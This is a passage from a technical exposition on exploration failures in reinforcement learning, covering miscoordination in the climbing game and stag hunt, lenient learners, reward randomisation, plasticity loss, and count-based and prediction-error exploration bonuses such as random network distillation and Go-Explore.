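The first action looks bad because the partner is exploring. Suppose both agents use an ε-greedy rule with one move in ten random, so that each departs from its preferred action about 7 per cent of the time. The row agent gains by moving from a payoff of 5 to one of 6, because its partner departs less than 8 per cent of the time. The column agent would gain by moving from 6 to 7 only if the row agent departed less than 5.4 per cent of the time, so the pair stops at 6. If both agents departed more than 8 per cent of the time, they would stay at 5.

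The risk of miscoordination grows with the size of the group. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, point out that if each of n agents explores with probability ε, the probability that at least one explores is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ten agents and ε = 0.1, at least one explores on about 65 per cent of steps.

Reducing exploration quickly also fails to solve the problem, as Matignon and colleagues found in the penalty game, a second game by Claus and Boutilier. Two pairs of matching actions each give a reward of 10, mixing actions from those pairs gives −100, and a safe pair gives 2. The agents chose each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value and T is a temperature that started at 5,000 and shrank after every round.

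| Temperature multiplied each round by | Trials that ended on a pair worth 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 62% |
| 0.995 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 97% |
| 0.998 | 73% |

With the fastest schedule, the temperature fell below 10 after about 60 rounds, so the agents committed to estimates they had formed while their partner was still acting at random. With the slowest, the temperature was still about 12 when the trial ended after 3,000 rounds, and those agents may have needed more time. Someone who did not know the game would have had little basis for choosing 0.997.

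Seeing the partner's actions does not help much. Claus and Boutilier tested agents that learned a separate value for every pair of actions. Such an agent can learn that one pair gives a reward of 11, but it weights each value by how often its partner has chosen each action, so its averages are much the same as before. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for policy gradients. A critic is a network that estimates returns during training. In the climbing game, a critic with information about all the agents gives each agent the same average gradient as a separate critic would.

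### The stag hunt and risk dominance

The stag hunt, which goes back to Rousseau, gives each hunter a separate reward, whereas the agents in the climbing game share every reward. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two hunters who both pursue the stag get 4 each, and two who both take a hare get 1 each. If they choose differently, the one who takes the hare gets 3 and the one who pursues the stag loses 10.

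Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. The stag pays each hunter more, but the hare is safer. Against a partner who tosses a coin, hunting stag averages −3 and hunting hare averages +2. In a symmetric game with two choices, the equilibrium whose action does better against such a partner is called risk-dominant. Let a be the payoff when both hunt stag, b for taking a hare while the partner hunts stag, c for hunting stag alone and d when both take a hare. The hare is then risk-dominant if

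d − c > a − b

Here that is 11 against 1. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner does so with a probability above

(d − c) / (a − b + d − c) = 11/12

or about 92 per cent. Under a policy gradient, each agent raises its own probability of hunting stag when its partner's is above this threshold and lowers it otherwise. If both start below the threshold, they push each other down to the hare. With random starting probabilities this happens (11/12)² = 84 per cent of the time, so they find the stag in at most 16 per cent of runs, which is the bound that Tang and colleagues prove. The true figure is much lower. If the steps are very small and follow the exact gradient, the pair succeeds only when their two probabilities add up to more than 22/12, and that happens 1.4 per cent of the time.

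Tang and colleagues trained pairs of agents with PPO and found that they rarely learned to hunt the stag together. Success became rarer as the researchers raised the loss for hunting it alone from 5 to 100. They ran ten seeds for each value, which is enough to show this trend but too few to measure small probabilities.

Results in *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems* (Pedersen and Crandall, 2026) seem to favour random exploration. In the paper's version of the stag hunt, three hunters on a grid must all surround the stag to earn 20 each, while a lone hunter can catch a hare for 10. Of 90 models trained with ε-greedy exploration, 41 always hunted the hare and 49 always hunted the stag, whoever their partners were. Models that acted entirely at random in a first phase and greedily in a second adjusted better to their partners.

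This is consistent with the argument about exploration, because most of the partners in training followed fixed strategies, so the learner's random choices gave it evidence about both options without making its partners unpredictable. The more flexible models did worse with cooperative partners in this game, scoring between 0.25 and 0.31, compared with 0.58 to 0.66 for the ε-greedy ones. The models chose among four ready-made strategies, not individual moves, and Pedersen and Crandall warn against assuming that the method works more widely.

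### Learners that forgive bad outcomes

If the partner's exploration causes most early penalties, an agent can ignore them. In the climbing game, an agent that remembers only the best reward each action has earned ends up with 11 recorded for its first action, and so does its partner. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) provides evidence for policy gradients by comparing four methods on repeated versions of the climbing and penalty games. In the climbing game, the method with an optimistic update earned 11 per round, while the others earned 7, 7 and 6. In the penalty game, the optimistic method still earned 10 per round once the penalty reached 25, while the others earned 2.

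Pure optimism fails when rewards are noisy. If the second pair in the climbing game gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal chance instead of a steady 7, an optimistic agent values that pair at 14 and prefers it to the best pair, which gives 11. Matignon and colleagues compared several ways of limiting optimism. The table gives the share of trials in which the agents found the best pair.

| Method | Fixed rewards | Second pair noisy | All pairs noisy |
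|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Ignore every bad outcome | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Learn more slowly from bad outcomes | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Trust the best reward according to how often it occurs | 100% | 100% | 58% |

The third method uses two learning rates, like the asymmetric learners described earlier, but it learns faster from good surprises than from bad ones. With a partner that keeps acting at random, both agents come to value their first action most only if the rate for bad surprises is less than a seventh of the rate for good ones. The last method did best, but it works only in games with a single state.

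Lenient learners start as optimists and gradually become ordinary averagers. Each action in each state has a temperature T, which falls with every visit, and the agent ignores a bad surprise with probability

1 − e^(−KT)

where K is a constant. With K = 2, the agent ignores 86 per cent of bad surprises when T is 1 and 18 per cent when T is 0.1. By then its partner should be exploring less, so a bad result says more about the action.

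In *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Palmer, Tuyls and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks with leniency, which means that agents sometimes ignore low rewards while learning. Two agents had to pick up an object together and carry it to one of two zones. The first zone always gave a reward of 0.8. The second gave 1 on 60 per cent of deliveries and 0.4 on the rest, an average of 0.76, so an agent that ignored too many low rewards would prefer it. Agents with two learning rates chose the first zone in 42.5 per cent of 40 runs. Lenient agents chose it in 75 per cent of runs with ordinary exploration, and in every run with the best settings of a method that tied exploration to the temperature, the value that controls leniency.

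Those settings matter because leniency can run out too early. When the agents had to get the object through a narrow passage, an older cooling method brought the temperature down within the first 100 episodes, before the final reward had affected the estimates for earlier steps. These agents needed 376 steps per delivery, compared with 46 for agents whose early steps cooled more slowly. Noise in the images caused another failure, because the program no longer recognised states it had visited and could not keep a useful temperature for each. Grouping similar images raised the success rate to 97.5 per cent. When Palmer and colleagues combined leniency with prioritised replay, a common method that reuses some past experiences more often than others, the agents consistently chose the worse zone.

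Forgiving penalties is also a mistake when the risk of incurring them is real. Matignon and colleagues tested purely optimistic agents in a pursuit game where two predators lost 50 for colliding or for attacking without support. Over the last 1,000 trials, these agents incurred 6,109 penalties, compared with 2,325 for ordinary Q-learners, though the optimistic agents also caught more prey.

### Training under altered payoffs

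Tang and colleagues keep the same learning rule but change the game's payoffs. Their method, reward randomisation, trains many separate pairs of agents, each under different randomly chosen payoffs. Some of these payoffs make hunting the stag safe enough for ordinary learning to find it. The method then tests every pair in the real game, keeps the best one and trains it further under the real payoffs.

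They prove that if each payoff in the stag hunt is drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, the probability that at least one of N such runs finds the stag policy is at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ. With ten runs, this probability is more than 99 per cent, whatever the real penalty. Ten ordinary restarts, each with a 1.4 per cent chance of success, would find it only 13 per cent of the time.

The method also worked in games with many steps. In Monster-Hunt, two agents on a small grid each earn a reward of 5 for catching a monster together. An agent earns 2 for an apple and loses 2 if it meets the monster alone. When the apple reward and the penalty were set to zero, pairs learned to stand together and wait for the monster. After further training under the original rewards, they learned to meet first and then chase it, which earned more reward. None of the six comparison methods, including a bonus for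 rarely visited states, did as well.

The largest gain came in a simplified two-player version of the online game Agar.io, where cells grow by eating smaller ones. Players who cooperate hunt faster, but the larger player can eat the smaller. Without a penalty for lost mass, reward randomisation reached an average reward of 8.9, compared with 3.3 for the best of the same number of ordinary runs and 3.2 for a curiosity bonus. All these results come from three seeds.

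A simpler change is to give both agents the sum of their rewards. In the stag hunt above, this lowers the threshold for hunting stag from 92 to 37.5 per cent. It was not enough in Monster-Hunt, and it cannot help in the climbing game, where the agents already receive the same reward.

Reward randomisation depends on a reward made of a few terms that a designer can vary, such as those for apples and monsters. If the relevant term is missing, sampling will not change it. Training many pairs also multiplies the computation required. Progress can be lost when training returns to the real payoffs, because a pair that has learned to hunt stag only 85 per cent of the time is below the 92 per cent threshold, and further training will lead it to hunt hare again. The critic also supplies the wrong baseline at first because it has learned to predict the altered rewards, so Tang and colleagues retrain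 it before they let the policies change again.

### Language agents whose matches all end alike

Language models that learn social games by playing against themselves can lose their learning signal in a related way. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on three games. In the first, each player tries to make the other say a secret word. In the second, players trade resources, and in the third, they bargain over a sum of money. One model plays both sides and receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

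In these zero-sum games, the players have no better joint reward to miss, so the risk of miscoordination does not explain the failure. As in the stag hunt, though, each side's training data depend on how the other plays. When the model plays both roles in the same few ways, nearly every match has the same outcome. The baseline for each role, a running average of its rewards, then equals the usual reward, so the advantage falls to zero. In the trading game, the smaller model's training reward and match length developed normally while its win rate against a fixed outside opponent collapsed.

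The proposed remedy, Dual-scale Evolutionary Policy Training (DEPT), keeps a fast and a slow running average of the reward. If the two agree, training has stopped moving. DEPT combines this with the match entropy H, which is 0 when all matches end the same way and 1 when wins, draws and losses are equally common, to set the strength of its intervention:

λ = [1 − tanh(|fast − slow|)] × √(1 − H)

For matches with the most common outcome, it then moves the baseline a fraction λ of the way towards the highest value the fast average has ever had, and for all other matches, towards the lowest. For example, λ is 0.89 if 95 per cent of matches are draws, the rest are split equally between wins and losses, both averages are now zero, and the fast average has ranged from −0.8 to 0.8.

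| Outcome | Share of matches | Ordinary advantage | Advantage under DEPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | 95% | 0 | −0.71 |
| Win | 2.5% | +1 | +1.71 |
| Loss | 2.5% | −1 | −0.29 |

DEPT gives the model an incentive to avoid draws. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with DEPT won 32 per cent of trading matches against GPT-5.1 and two small Gemini models, compared with 21 per cent for the best other method. In the secret-word game it won 57 per cent, compared with 46. The trading comparison favoured the other methods, because their scores came from their best point in training and DEPT's came from the end. Removing any one part of DEPT lowered its performance.

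The table also shows the remedy penalising a draw more than a loss, which happens whenever λ times the range of the fast average exceeds 1. The model may then learn to lose in new ways for a while, though the effect weakens as outcomes become more varied. A more lasting problem would arise in a game like noughts and crosses, where good play by both sides always leads to a draw. DEPT would treat the resulting steady averages and identical outcomes as an impasse and push the model away from correct play.

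## When the environment changes and the agent does not

In the climbing game and the stag hunt, the reward for an action depended on partners who were also learning. A lone agent faces a similar problem when its surroundings change, such as when a delivery robot's usual corridor closes or a faster one opens. An agent that found the best policy before the change may no longer try the actions that would reveal the change, and the policy then becomes a learning trap.

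### How long a neglected action goes untried

Suppose an agent keeps a value estimate for each of two actions and chooses between them with a softmax rule. It tries the action with the lower estimate with probability

1 / (1 + e^(gap/T))

where the gap is the difference between the estimates and T is the temperature. The table gives the average number of steps between tries.

| Gap | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 |
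|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 149 | 4 |
| 1 | 22,000 | 8 |
| 2 | 485 million | 56 |

Suppose action A is worth 1, B is worth 0, the temperature is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.3. B's value then rises to 2. The agent first tries B after about 22,000 steps on average, which raises its estimate of B to 0.6. The next try comes about 56 steps later and raises the estimate to 1.02, just above A's. Nearly all the delay comes before the first try.

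Now suppose instead that A drops from 1 to −1. Two pulls of A bring its estimate down to −0.02, below B's. A change of 2 in the reward takes two steps to register if it affects the action in use, but about 22,000 if it improves the other one. (An agent that averages all its past rewards is slow in both cases. After 1,000 rewards of 1, it needs 1,000 rewards of −1 to bring the average down to zero.)

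A larger reward gap delays the discovery that the other action has improved. Multiplying every reward by five at a temperature of 0.5 lengthens the wait from 8 steps to 22,000, although the best action stays the same. An ε-greedy agent doesn't have this problem because it makes the same share of random moves whatever the gap.

Raising the temperature also loses reward. At 0.5, the agent takes the worse action on about one step in eight, which loses 0.12 per step. At 0.1, it loses almost nothing until B improves, but then loses about 22,000 in total before it learns of the change. The lower temperature is better if such changes happen less than about once every 185,000 steps.

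Zgonnikov and Lubashevsky (2013), in *Unstable Dynamics of Adaptation in Unknown Environment due to Novelty Seeking*, studied a softmax learner that also becomes averse to whatever it has chosen often. With two equally rewarded options and a weak aversion, it settled permanently on one, and which one depended on where it started. With a stronger aversion, it could keep switching between them.

### A blocked route and a shortcut

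*Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) reports a maze experiment with the same asymmetry. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, after which it returned to the start, and 0 for every other move. One version, Dyna-Q, combines Q-learning with a model, a record of where each move led and what it earned. After every real move, it also updates its value estimates using ten simulated moves from the model, so the value of the goal spreads quickly through the maze.

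In the blocking task, the Dyna-Q agent had 1,000 steps to learn a short route. Sutton then closed that route and opened a longer one. The old route now led into a wall, and each failed attempt corrected the agent's model. The agent reliably found the new route after about 800 steps.

In the shortcut task, Dyna-Q had 3,000 steps to learn a long route. Sutton then opened a shorter route and left the long one unchanged. Dyna-Q did not find the shortcut. Its model still had a wall there, and its usual route kept earning rewards, so it never made the move that would have corrected the model. More planning would not have helped, because every simulated move came from the same outdated model.

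Dyna-Q always took the move with the highest estimate, but occasional random moves would hardly have helped. If one move in ten is random and there are four directions, each move with a lower estimate has a probability of 0.025. An agent that needs five such moves in a row to reach a shortcut will make them about once in 100 million attempts.

Even a blocked route does not always lead to relearning. A third version, Dyna-AHC, which stores a policy separately from its value estimates, earned almost no reward in the 2,000 steps after the blockage. This is probably because bumping into a wall gave a reward of 0 rather than a penalty. Once the estimated value of the agent's square had fallen to zero, further bumps produced no error to learn from, even if the policy still strongly favoured the old route.

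Sutton's remedy, Dyna-Q+, adds a bonus to the reward in its updates:

r + κ√τ

Here τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state, and κ sets the size of the bonus. The model also includes actions the agent has never tried, which are assumed to earn no reward and leave the agent in the same state. Because planning spreads the bonus backwards like any other reward, the bonus can lead the agent through a long series of moves to test a distant action. Dyna-Q+ was the only version that found the shortcut.

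The choice of κ determines how long this takes. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the goal is 16 moves away, so the current square is worth 0.95¹⁵, or 0.46. Testing a nearby wall wastes one step, which reduces that value by 5 per cent, or about 0.023. With κ = 0.001, the bonus exceeds this loss after about 540 steps without a test. With κ = 0.0001, the setting that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) used in a rerun of the blocking maze, it takes about 54,000 steps. The agent may set out sooner if several untested moves lie along the way, because their bonuses add up.

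*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits Dyna-Q+ with the first exploration bonus. Unlike many later bonuses, which only shrink as the agent repeats an action, this one grows again while the action goes untried, as a changing environment requires. The disadvantage is that the agent never stops retesting neglected actions. Dyna-Q+ earned slightly less reward than the other agents before the shortcut opened, and Sutton expected it to do worse in the long run in a maze that never changed. He suggested a second learning process that would match the bonus to how changeable the environment is.

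Later agents also stop gathering data about alternatives once they are skilled. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, gave a deep Q-learner 20 episodes of a skilled policy's data on a 40-by-40 grid. It quickly learned the best route to the goal and then explored nothing else. Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, studied agents in a branching maze. Agents that pursued reward too eagerly often failed to learn where it was. The fastest agents had only a 2.5 to 5 per cent chance per step of switching from exploring to seeking reward. The maze never changed, but agents with incomplete maps of it would be poorly prepared if it did.

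*Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that PPO coped well with changes in reward but had trouble when colours in its observations were suddenly swapped. PPO recovered at once when the original colours returned, which suggests that its policy had changed little in the meantime.

### When the network stops learning

In these examples, the agent lacks data about the better option. An agent with a neural network can also have that data and fail to learn from it, and its behaviour looks much the same. Researchers established the main forms of this failure between 2022 and 2024.

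Loss of plasticity means that a network becomes worse at learning from new data. The clearest evidence comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, in which Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on a long sequence of tasks. In each task, the networks had to tell two kinds of object apart. They reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a simple linear model, and sometimes worse. Neither reward imbalance nor poor exploration can explain this decline, because the training involved no rewards or exploration.

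Dohare and colleagues also used PPO to train a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The ant walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. In a second test with constant friction, the ant improved for about 3 million steps, but then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Long training can therefore cause policy collapse even when the environment does not change. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found a similar gradual decline in several other simulated robots, and prevented it by limiting the size of the network's weights.

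Primacy bias is overfitting to early experience. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let an agent collect 100 data points on a running task and updated it 100,000 times on them before normal training. It had still not recovered after almost a million new steps. In another experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed badly. A new agent with the same settings soon came close to the best possible performance when it started with the failed agent's stored data. The failed agent had therefore collected useful data but had not learned from them. Periodically resetting part or all of the network, while keeping the data, improved results on many tasks.

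A reset also changes the agent's behaviour, which makes it explore. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (Nikishin, Oh and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that avoids this change. The method freezes the last layers of the network and adds two identical new copies of them, adding the output of one and subtracting the output of the other. These outputs cancel, so the agent behaves as before. Training then changes only one of the copies, which gives the agent a fresh network to learn with.

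They tried this on agents that had stopped improving at Atari games. In Phoenix it doubled the final score, so the old network had probably lost plasticity. In Assault it made no difference. At a score of about 2,800, that game enters a new phase that requires a previously irrelevant action. The agent had stopped improving because it did not explore that action, as in the shortcut maze.

### Where the evidence stands in 2026

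Work from 2026 attributes some of these failures to other causes. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, reran the ant experiment with changing friction 100 times. The ant's policy chooses a force for each joint by adding random noise to an average, and the standard deviation σ of that noise sets how much the agent explores. In ordinary PPO, σ shrank towards zero as performance collapsed. A penalty on large weights, one of the established remedies, kept σ higher. Ordinary PPO did equally well without the penalty when the researchers made its σ follow the same course.

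A small σ harms learning because the agent tries little that is new and its updates become unstable. Grieco and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the gradient grows at least as fast as 1/σ. To separate the two effects, they reduced the learning rate in proportion to σ². This prevented the collapse, but the reward stayed just above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the successful methods. That suggests the agent also needed to explore, although such a low learning rate would slow adaptation by itself.

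They also locked one joint of a trained robot arm. Resetting σ to its original value let the arm relearn its task within 100 rounds of training, and the reset also worked better than the alternatives on a real robot. They conclude that σ fully explains why the established remedies work. Their evidence supports this for the ant, but the explanation cannot apply to the image classifiers, which have no σ.

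Another possible cause is value divergence, in which an agent's value estimates grow without limit. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to the sensors of three simulated robots. Periodic resets helped on the two harder tasks, and the advantage of resetting grew with the noise across all three. Plasticity fell mostly early in training. But in the worst failure, on the same running task as the 2022 primacy experiments, the value estimates diverged and the agent never recovered. Earlier work had proposed early divergence as the cause of primacy bias. On the easiest task, noise preserved plasticity, and agents with more plasticity did slightly worse.

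An agent can also stop improving because its policy changes too much at each update. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) took PPO agents that had stopped improving and constrained their policies to stay closer to older versions. The agents immediately began improving again and reached the level of agents trained that way from the start. Loosening the constraint on good agents brought them down to the level of the stalled ones. The stalled networks could evidently still learn, but each update was too large for the noisy data it was based on. Running more simulations in parallel also solved the problem.

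Loss of plasticity is therefore real, but a stalled agent is weak evidence of it. *AltNet* (2025) states that the precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) attributes part of it to fading gradients, whereas the ant's gradients grow as σ shrinks. The cause may differ between agents, so an engineer has to test the agent at hand.

### Tests that tell the causes apart

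| Test | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score a known better policy under the same reward | It earns more, so the agent is not at the optimum | It earns less, so the reward does not favour the intended behaviour |
| Force the neglected action for a time | The agent keeps using it, so it had lacked data | The action is worse, needs more practice, or the network cannot learn from it |
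| Train a fresh network on the same data | It learns a better policy, so the old network was at fault | The data probably lack what the agent needs |
| Shift or rescale every reward | Behaviour improves, so the level or size of the rewards was hindering learning | The cause probably lies elsewhere |

The natural first step is to score a better policy, which shows whether to repair the reward or the learning. If the environment has changed, the better policy can come from a new agent trained from scratch under the new conditions. If the agent has collapsed in a constant environment, an earlier saved version can be used. For example, the ant after 3 million steps would easily outscore the ant after 20 million. The comparison must use the same discount factor and episode length as training.

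*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) reports an intervention close to forcing an action. Under a reward with penalties, agents without an exploration bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps, while agents with a bonus reached it within the first few thousand. One of the two bonuses was only about 0.3 times the size of the penalty, so it did not work simply by outweighing the penalty. The paper concludes that the agents without a bonus failed because they did not sample the goal, not because they could not estimate its value.

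A bonus alters the reward, however, so it is cleaner to force the action with the reward unchanged and then let the agent choose again. The forced period must be long enough to change the agent's later choice. Two tries of B are enough in the two-action example, but the agent in Shi and colleagues' model had to stay on the better branch until it had adapted its internal code. In a maze, the engineer has to force the whole route.

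A fresh network that gathers new data may succeed because of its exploration rather than its plasticity. The new agent in Nikishin and colleagues' experiment gathered new data, and its early random behaviour may have helped. Training only on the stored data avoids this problem, but then the agent cannot test actions missing from that data. Plasticity injection is a useful check because it leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged at first. If the policy has an adjustable σ, resetting σ alone is also worth trying, since a full reset may restore exploration along with plasticity.

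Rescaling the rewards does not change the best policy, and neither does adding a constant to every reward when episodes have a fixed length. If either change leads the agent to abandon its original behaviour, that behaviour was a learning trap. In the two-action example, halving the rewards cuts the wait for B from 22,000 steps to 149. A null result is weak evidence against a trap if the software automatically rescales rewards or subtracts their average.

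Even if shifting the rewards helps the agent, the network may still be part of the problem. A constant in every reward can greatly shift the values the agent has to learn, and Bordne and Biedenkapp cite evidence that learning targets with such large offsets cause especially severe loss of plasticity. Removing the constant could therefore help by preserving the network's plasticity as well as by encouraging exploration. Comparing an agent whose rewards are shifted with one that gets a fresh network but keeps the original rewards would help separate these effects.

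If a better policy exists and none of the other tests helps the agent reach it, the agent's policy updates may be too large. Restarting training from a saved copy of the agent with smaller updates, as Beukman and colleagues did, tests this directly.

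## Distant rewards and exploration bonuses

To find the maze shortcut, the agent would have had to make several unusual moves in a row. Any distant reward poses this problem, and a small nearby reward makes it worse because the agent can settle for that instead. The standard remedy is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for trying what is new, rare or poorly predicted. Bonuses have helped agents escape some well-known learning traps, but a badly chosen bonus can create a new one.

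### A small reward nearby and a large one far away

RiverSwim, a standard test from Strehl and Littman's *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (2008), is a chain of six states in a river that flows to the left. Swimming left always works, but an agent that swims right may stay in place or drift back. The agent earns 5 each time it swims left at the left end and 10,000 each time it swims right at the right end. As *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) points out, staying at the left end earns 1,000 in an episode of 200 steps. One reward at the right end equals the total from ten such episodes, but the agent earns nothing on the way there. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses rewards of 0.1 and 1 and notes that agents often settle on always swimming left.

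The difficulty is easier to calculate in DeepSea, an N-by-N grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and drops one row per step, moving left or right each time. It receives a reward of 1 only if it moves right at every step. If it chooses left or right with equal probability, it succeeds on average once in 2ᴺ episodes, which is 1,024 for N = 10 and more than a billion for N = 30.

The version in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also penalises each move to the right by 0.01/N. The penalties total at most 0.01 over the whole route, but moving left looks better until the agent has found the reward. If the agent learns to move left but still makes one move in ten at random, it moves right on one step in twenty. With N = 10, it then reaches the reward about once in ten trillion episodes. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a similar problem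 in a grid where the agent has to walk past small toxic clouds to reach a large coin.

Settling for the near reward can be optimal. Suppose the near reward gives 0.1 per step from now on and the far one gives 1 per step after a walk of d steps. With discount factor γ, the far reward is worth more only if γᵈ is above 0.1. For γ = 0.95, this holds up to 44 steps. Beyond that, staying is optimal, and a designer who wants the agent to walk has to raise the discount factor or change the rewards.

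One simple remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds a multiple of the policy entropy to the reward to keep the agent's choices varied. In DeepSea, the most varied policy is the coin toss, so this bonus can at best bring the agent back to one success in 2ᴺ episodes. Whitney and colleagues saw the same weakness in a long hallway with a goal worth up to 0.1 near the start and another worth 1 at the far end. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm with a built-in entropy bonus, got stuck at the near goal.

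### Counting visits

A count-based bonus rewards the agent for going somewhere in particular. If the agent has taken an action n times in a given state, it learns from

r + β/√n

instead of from r alone, where β sets the size of the bonus. Suppose an agent in DeepSea has moved right twice and then left. The untried move to the right on the third row now has the largest bonus, and learning spreads that bonus back to the start like any other reward. In the next episode the agent therefore moves right three times. It extends its route by a row every few episodes and doesn't have to wait for N lucky coin tosses.

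Kolter and Ng attribute this formula to Strehl and Littman in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (2009). With a suitable β, such an agent is very likely to act almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. That number grows polynomially with the size of the task, whereas random exploration can need exponentially many steps.

Upper confidence bounds, a related method for choosing between levers, pick the lever with the highest value of

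average reward + c√(ln t / n)

where t is the total number of pulls so far and c sets the size of the bonus. Because ln t keeps growing, the agent always returns to a neglected lever eventually, as Dyna-Q+ did in the maze. A bonus of β/√n stays the same while the agent ignores the lever, so the agent can give up on it for good.

### How large the bonus has to be

The earlier lever B shows how much β matters. It gives +99 with a chance of 2 per cent and −1 otherwise, and the alternative always gives 0. Until its first win, B's average is −1, so the bonus has to outweigh a gap of 1. It does so only while n is below β². (The safe lever has a bonus too, which delays some tries of B, but that bonus shrinks towards zero with use.)

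| β | Tries of B before the agent gives up | Chance of at least one win |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 17% |
| 6 | 36 | 52% |
| 12.2 | 149 | 95% |

The larger bonus makes an agent lose more reward when a lever really is bad. An agent with β = 12.2 tries a lever that always gives −1 about 149 times and loses 149. If the lever always gives −0.1, the agent tries it nearly 14,900 times and loses almost 1,490, because a small gap takes longer to outweigh the bonus. A designer who doesn't know how rare the wins are can't tell in advance whether the larger bonus is worth this loss.

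The square root in the formula keeps the bonus from shrinking faster than the chance error in an average reward. B's rewards have a standard deviation of 14, so the typical chance error in its average is 14/√n. A bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n eventually becomes too small to cover such errors. Kolter and Ng prove that for any such bonus there is a task in which the agent has more than a 15 per cent chance of remaining clearly below the optimum for an unlimited number of steps. The task has two levers, one with a random reward and one with a slightly lower fixed reward.

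Kolter and Ng nevertheless propose a faster-shrinking bonus, β/(1 + n). With β = 12, it allows 11 tries of B before the first win, compared with 144 under the square-root formula. They prove that with a suitable β their agent soon does almost as well as an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs what it could learn against the time left to use it. Even that learner may never find the best lever. An agent can therefore become locked in even though each of its decisions was sensible given what it knew.

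### Prediction errors and Montezuma's Revenge

Counting visits to each screen is impractical in most video games, because the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. One substitute is the pseudo-count, which is calculated from how much a model's predicted probability of a screen rises after the model trains on it once more. Another is to train a network to predict something about each screen and use its error as the bonus, because the error is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks with experience.

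Researchers have tested these ideas mainly on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms, collects keys and avoids deadly obstacles. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent moving at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

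A bonus for errors in predicting what the agent will see next attracts the agent to anything random. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, because the agent could watch static forever. Burda and colleagues observed a version of it in a game that sometimes repeated the agent's previous move at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict which room it would see next. The agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms and scored 400, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a bonus.

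Random network distillation (RND) avoids this by giving the network something predictable to learn. The bonus for a screen s is

‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

where f is a network with fixed random weights and f̂ is a second network that learns to copy its output on the screens the agent has seen. The output of f is meaningless, but it is always the same for the same screen, so the error mostly reflects how unfamiliar the screen is. With this bonus PPO scored 8,152, well above the human average of 4,753. Even agents that never received the game's own rewards found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms.

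However, RND did not solve the problem of near and distant rewards. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens one door. To finish the level, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors and give up the immediate rewards for opening nearer ones. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus was too small to make saving the keys worthwhile, so the agent rarely finished the level. RND also earned no positive reward in Pitfall! and scored slightly below plain PPO in Solaris.

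### Returning first, then exploring

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, suggest two reasons why exploration bonuses fail on long tasks. In "detachment", the agent loses track of a promising area. It may use up the bonus on the way to a junction, explore one branch and then have no bonus left to lead it back to the other. In "derailment", exploratory moves keep the agent from getting back to a promising state. If each move has a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong, the agent completes a 100-step route without a mistake about 0.6 per cent of the time.

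Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has reached. It picks one and returns to it without exploring, usually by restoring a saved game state, and only then makes random moves. The paper *Go-Explore* (2019) compares this to searching a house by turning on the lights in one room, then in the adjacent rooms, until the whole house is lit. In a corridor of 50 steps that each require a correct coin toss, an agent that always returns to its farthest point needs two tries per step on average, or about 100 in all, while one that starts from the beginning each time needs about a quadrillion.

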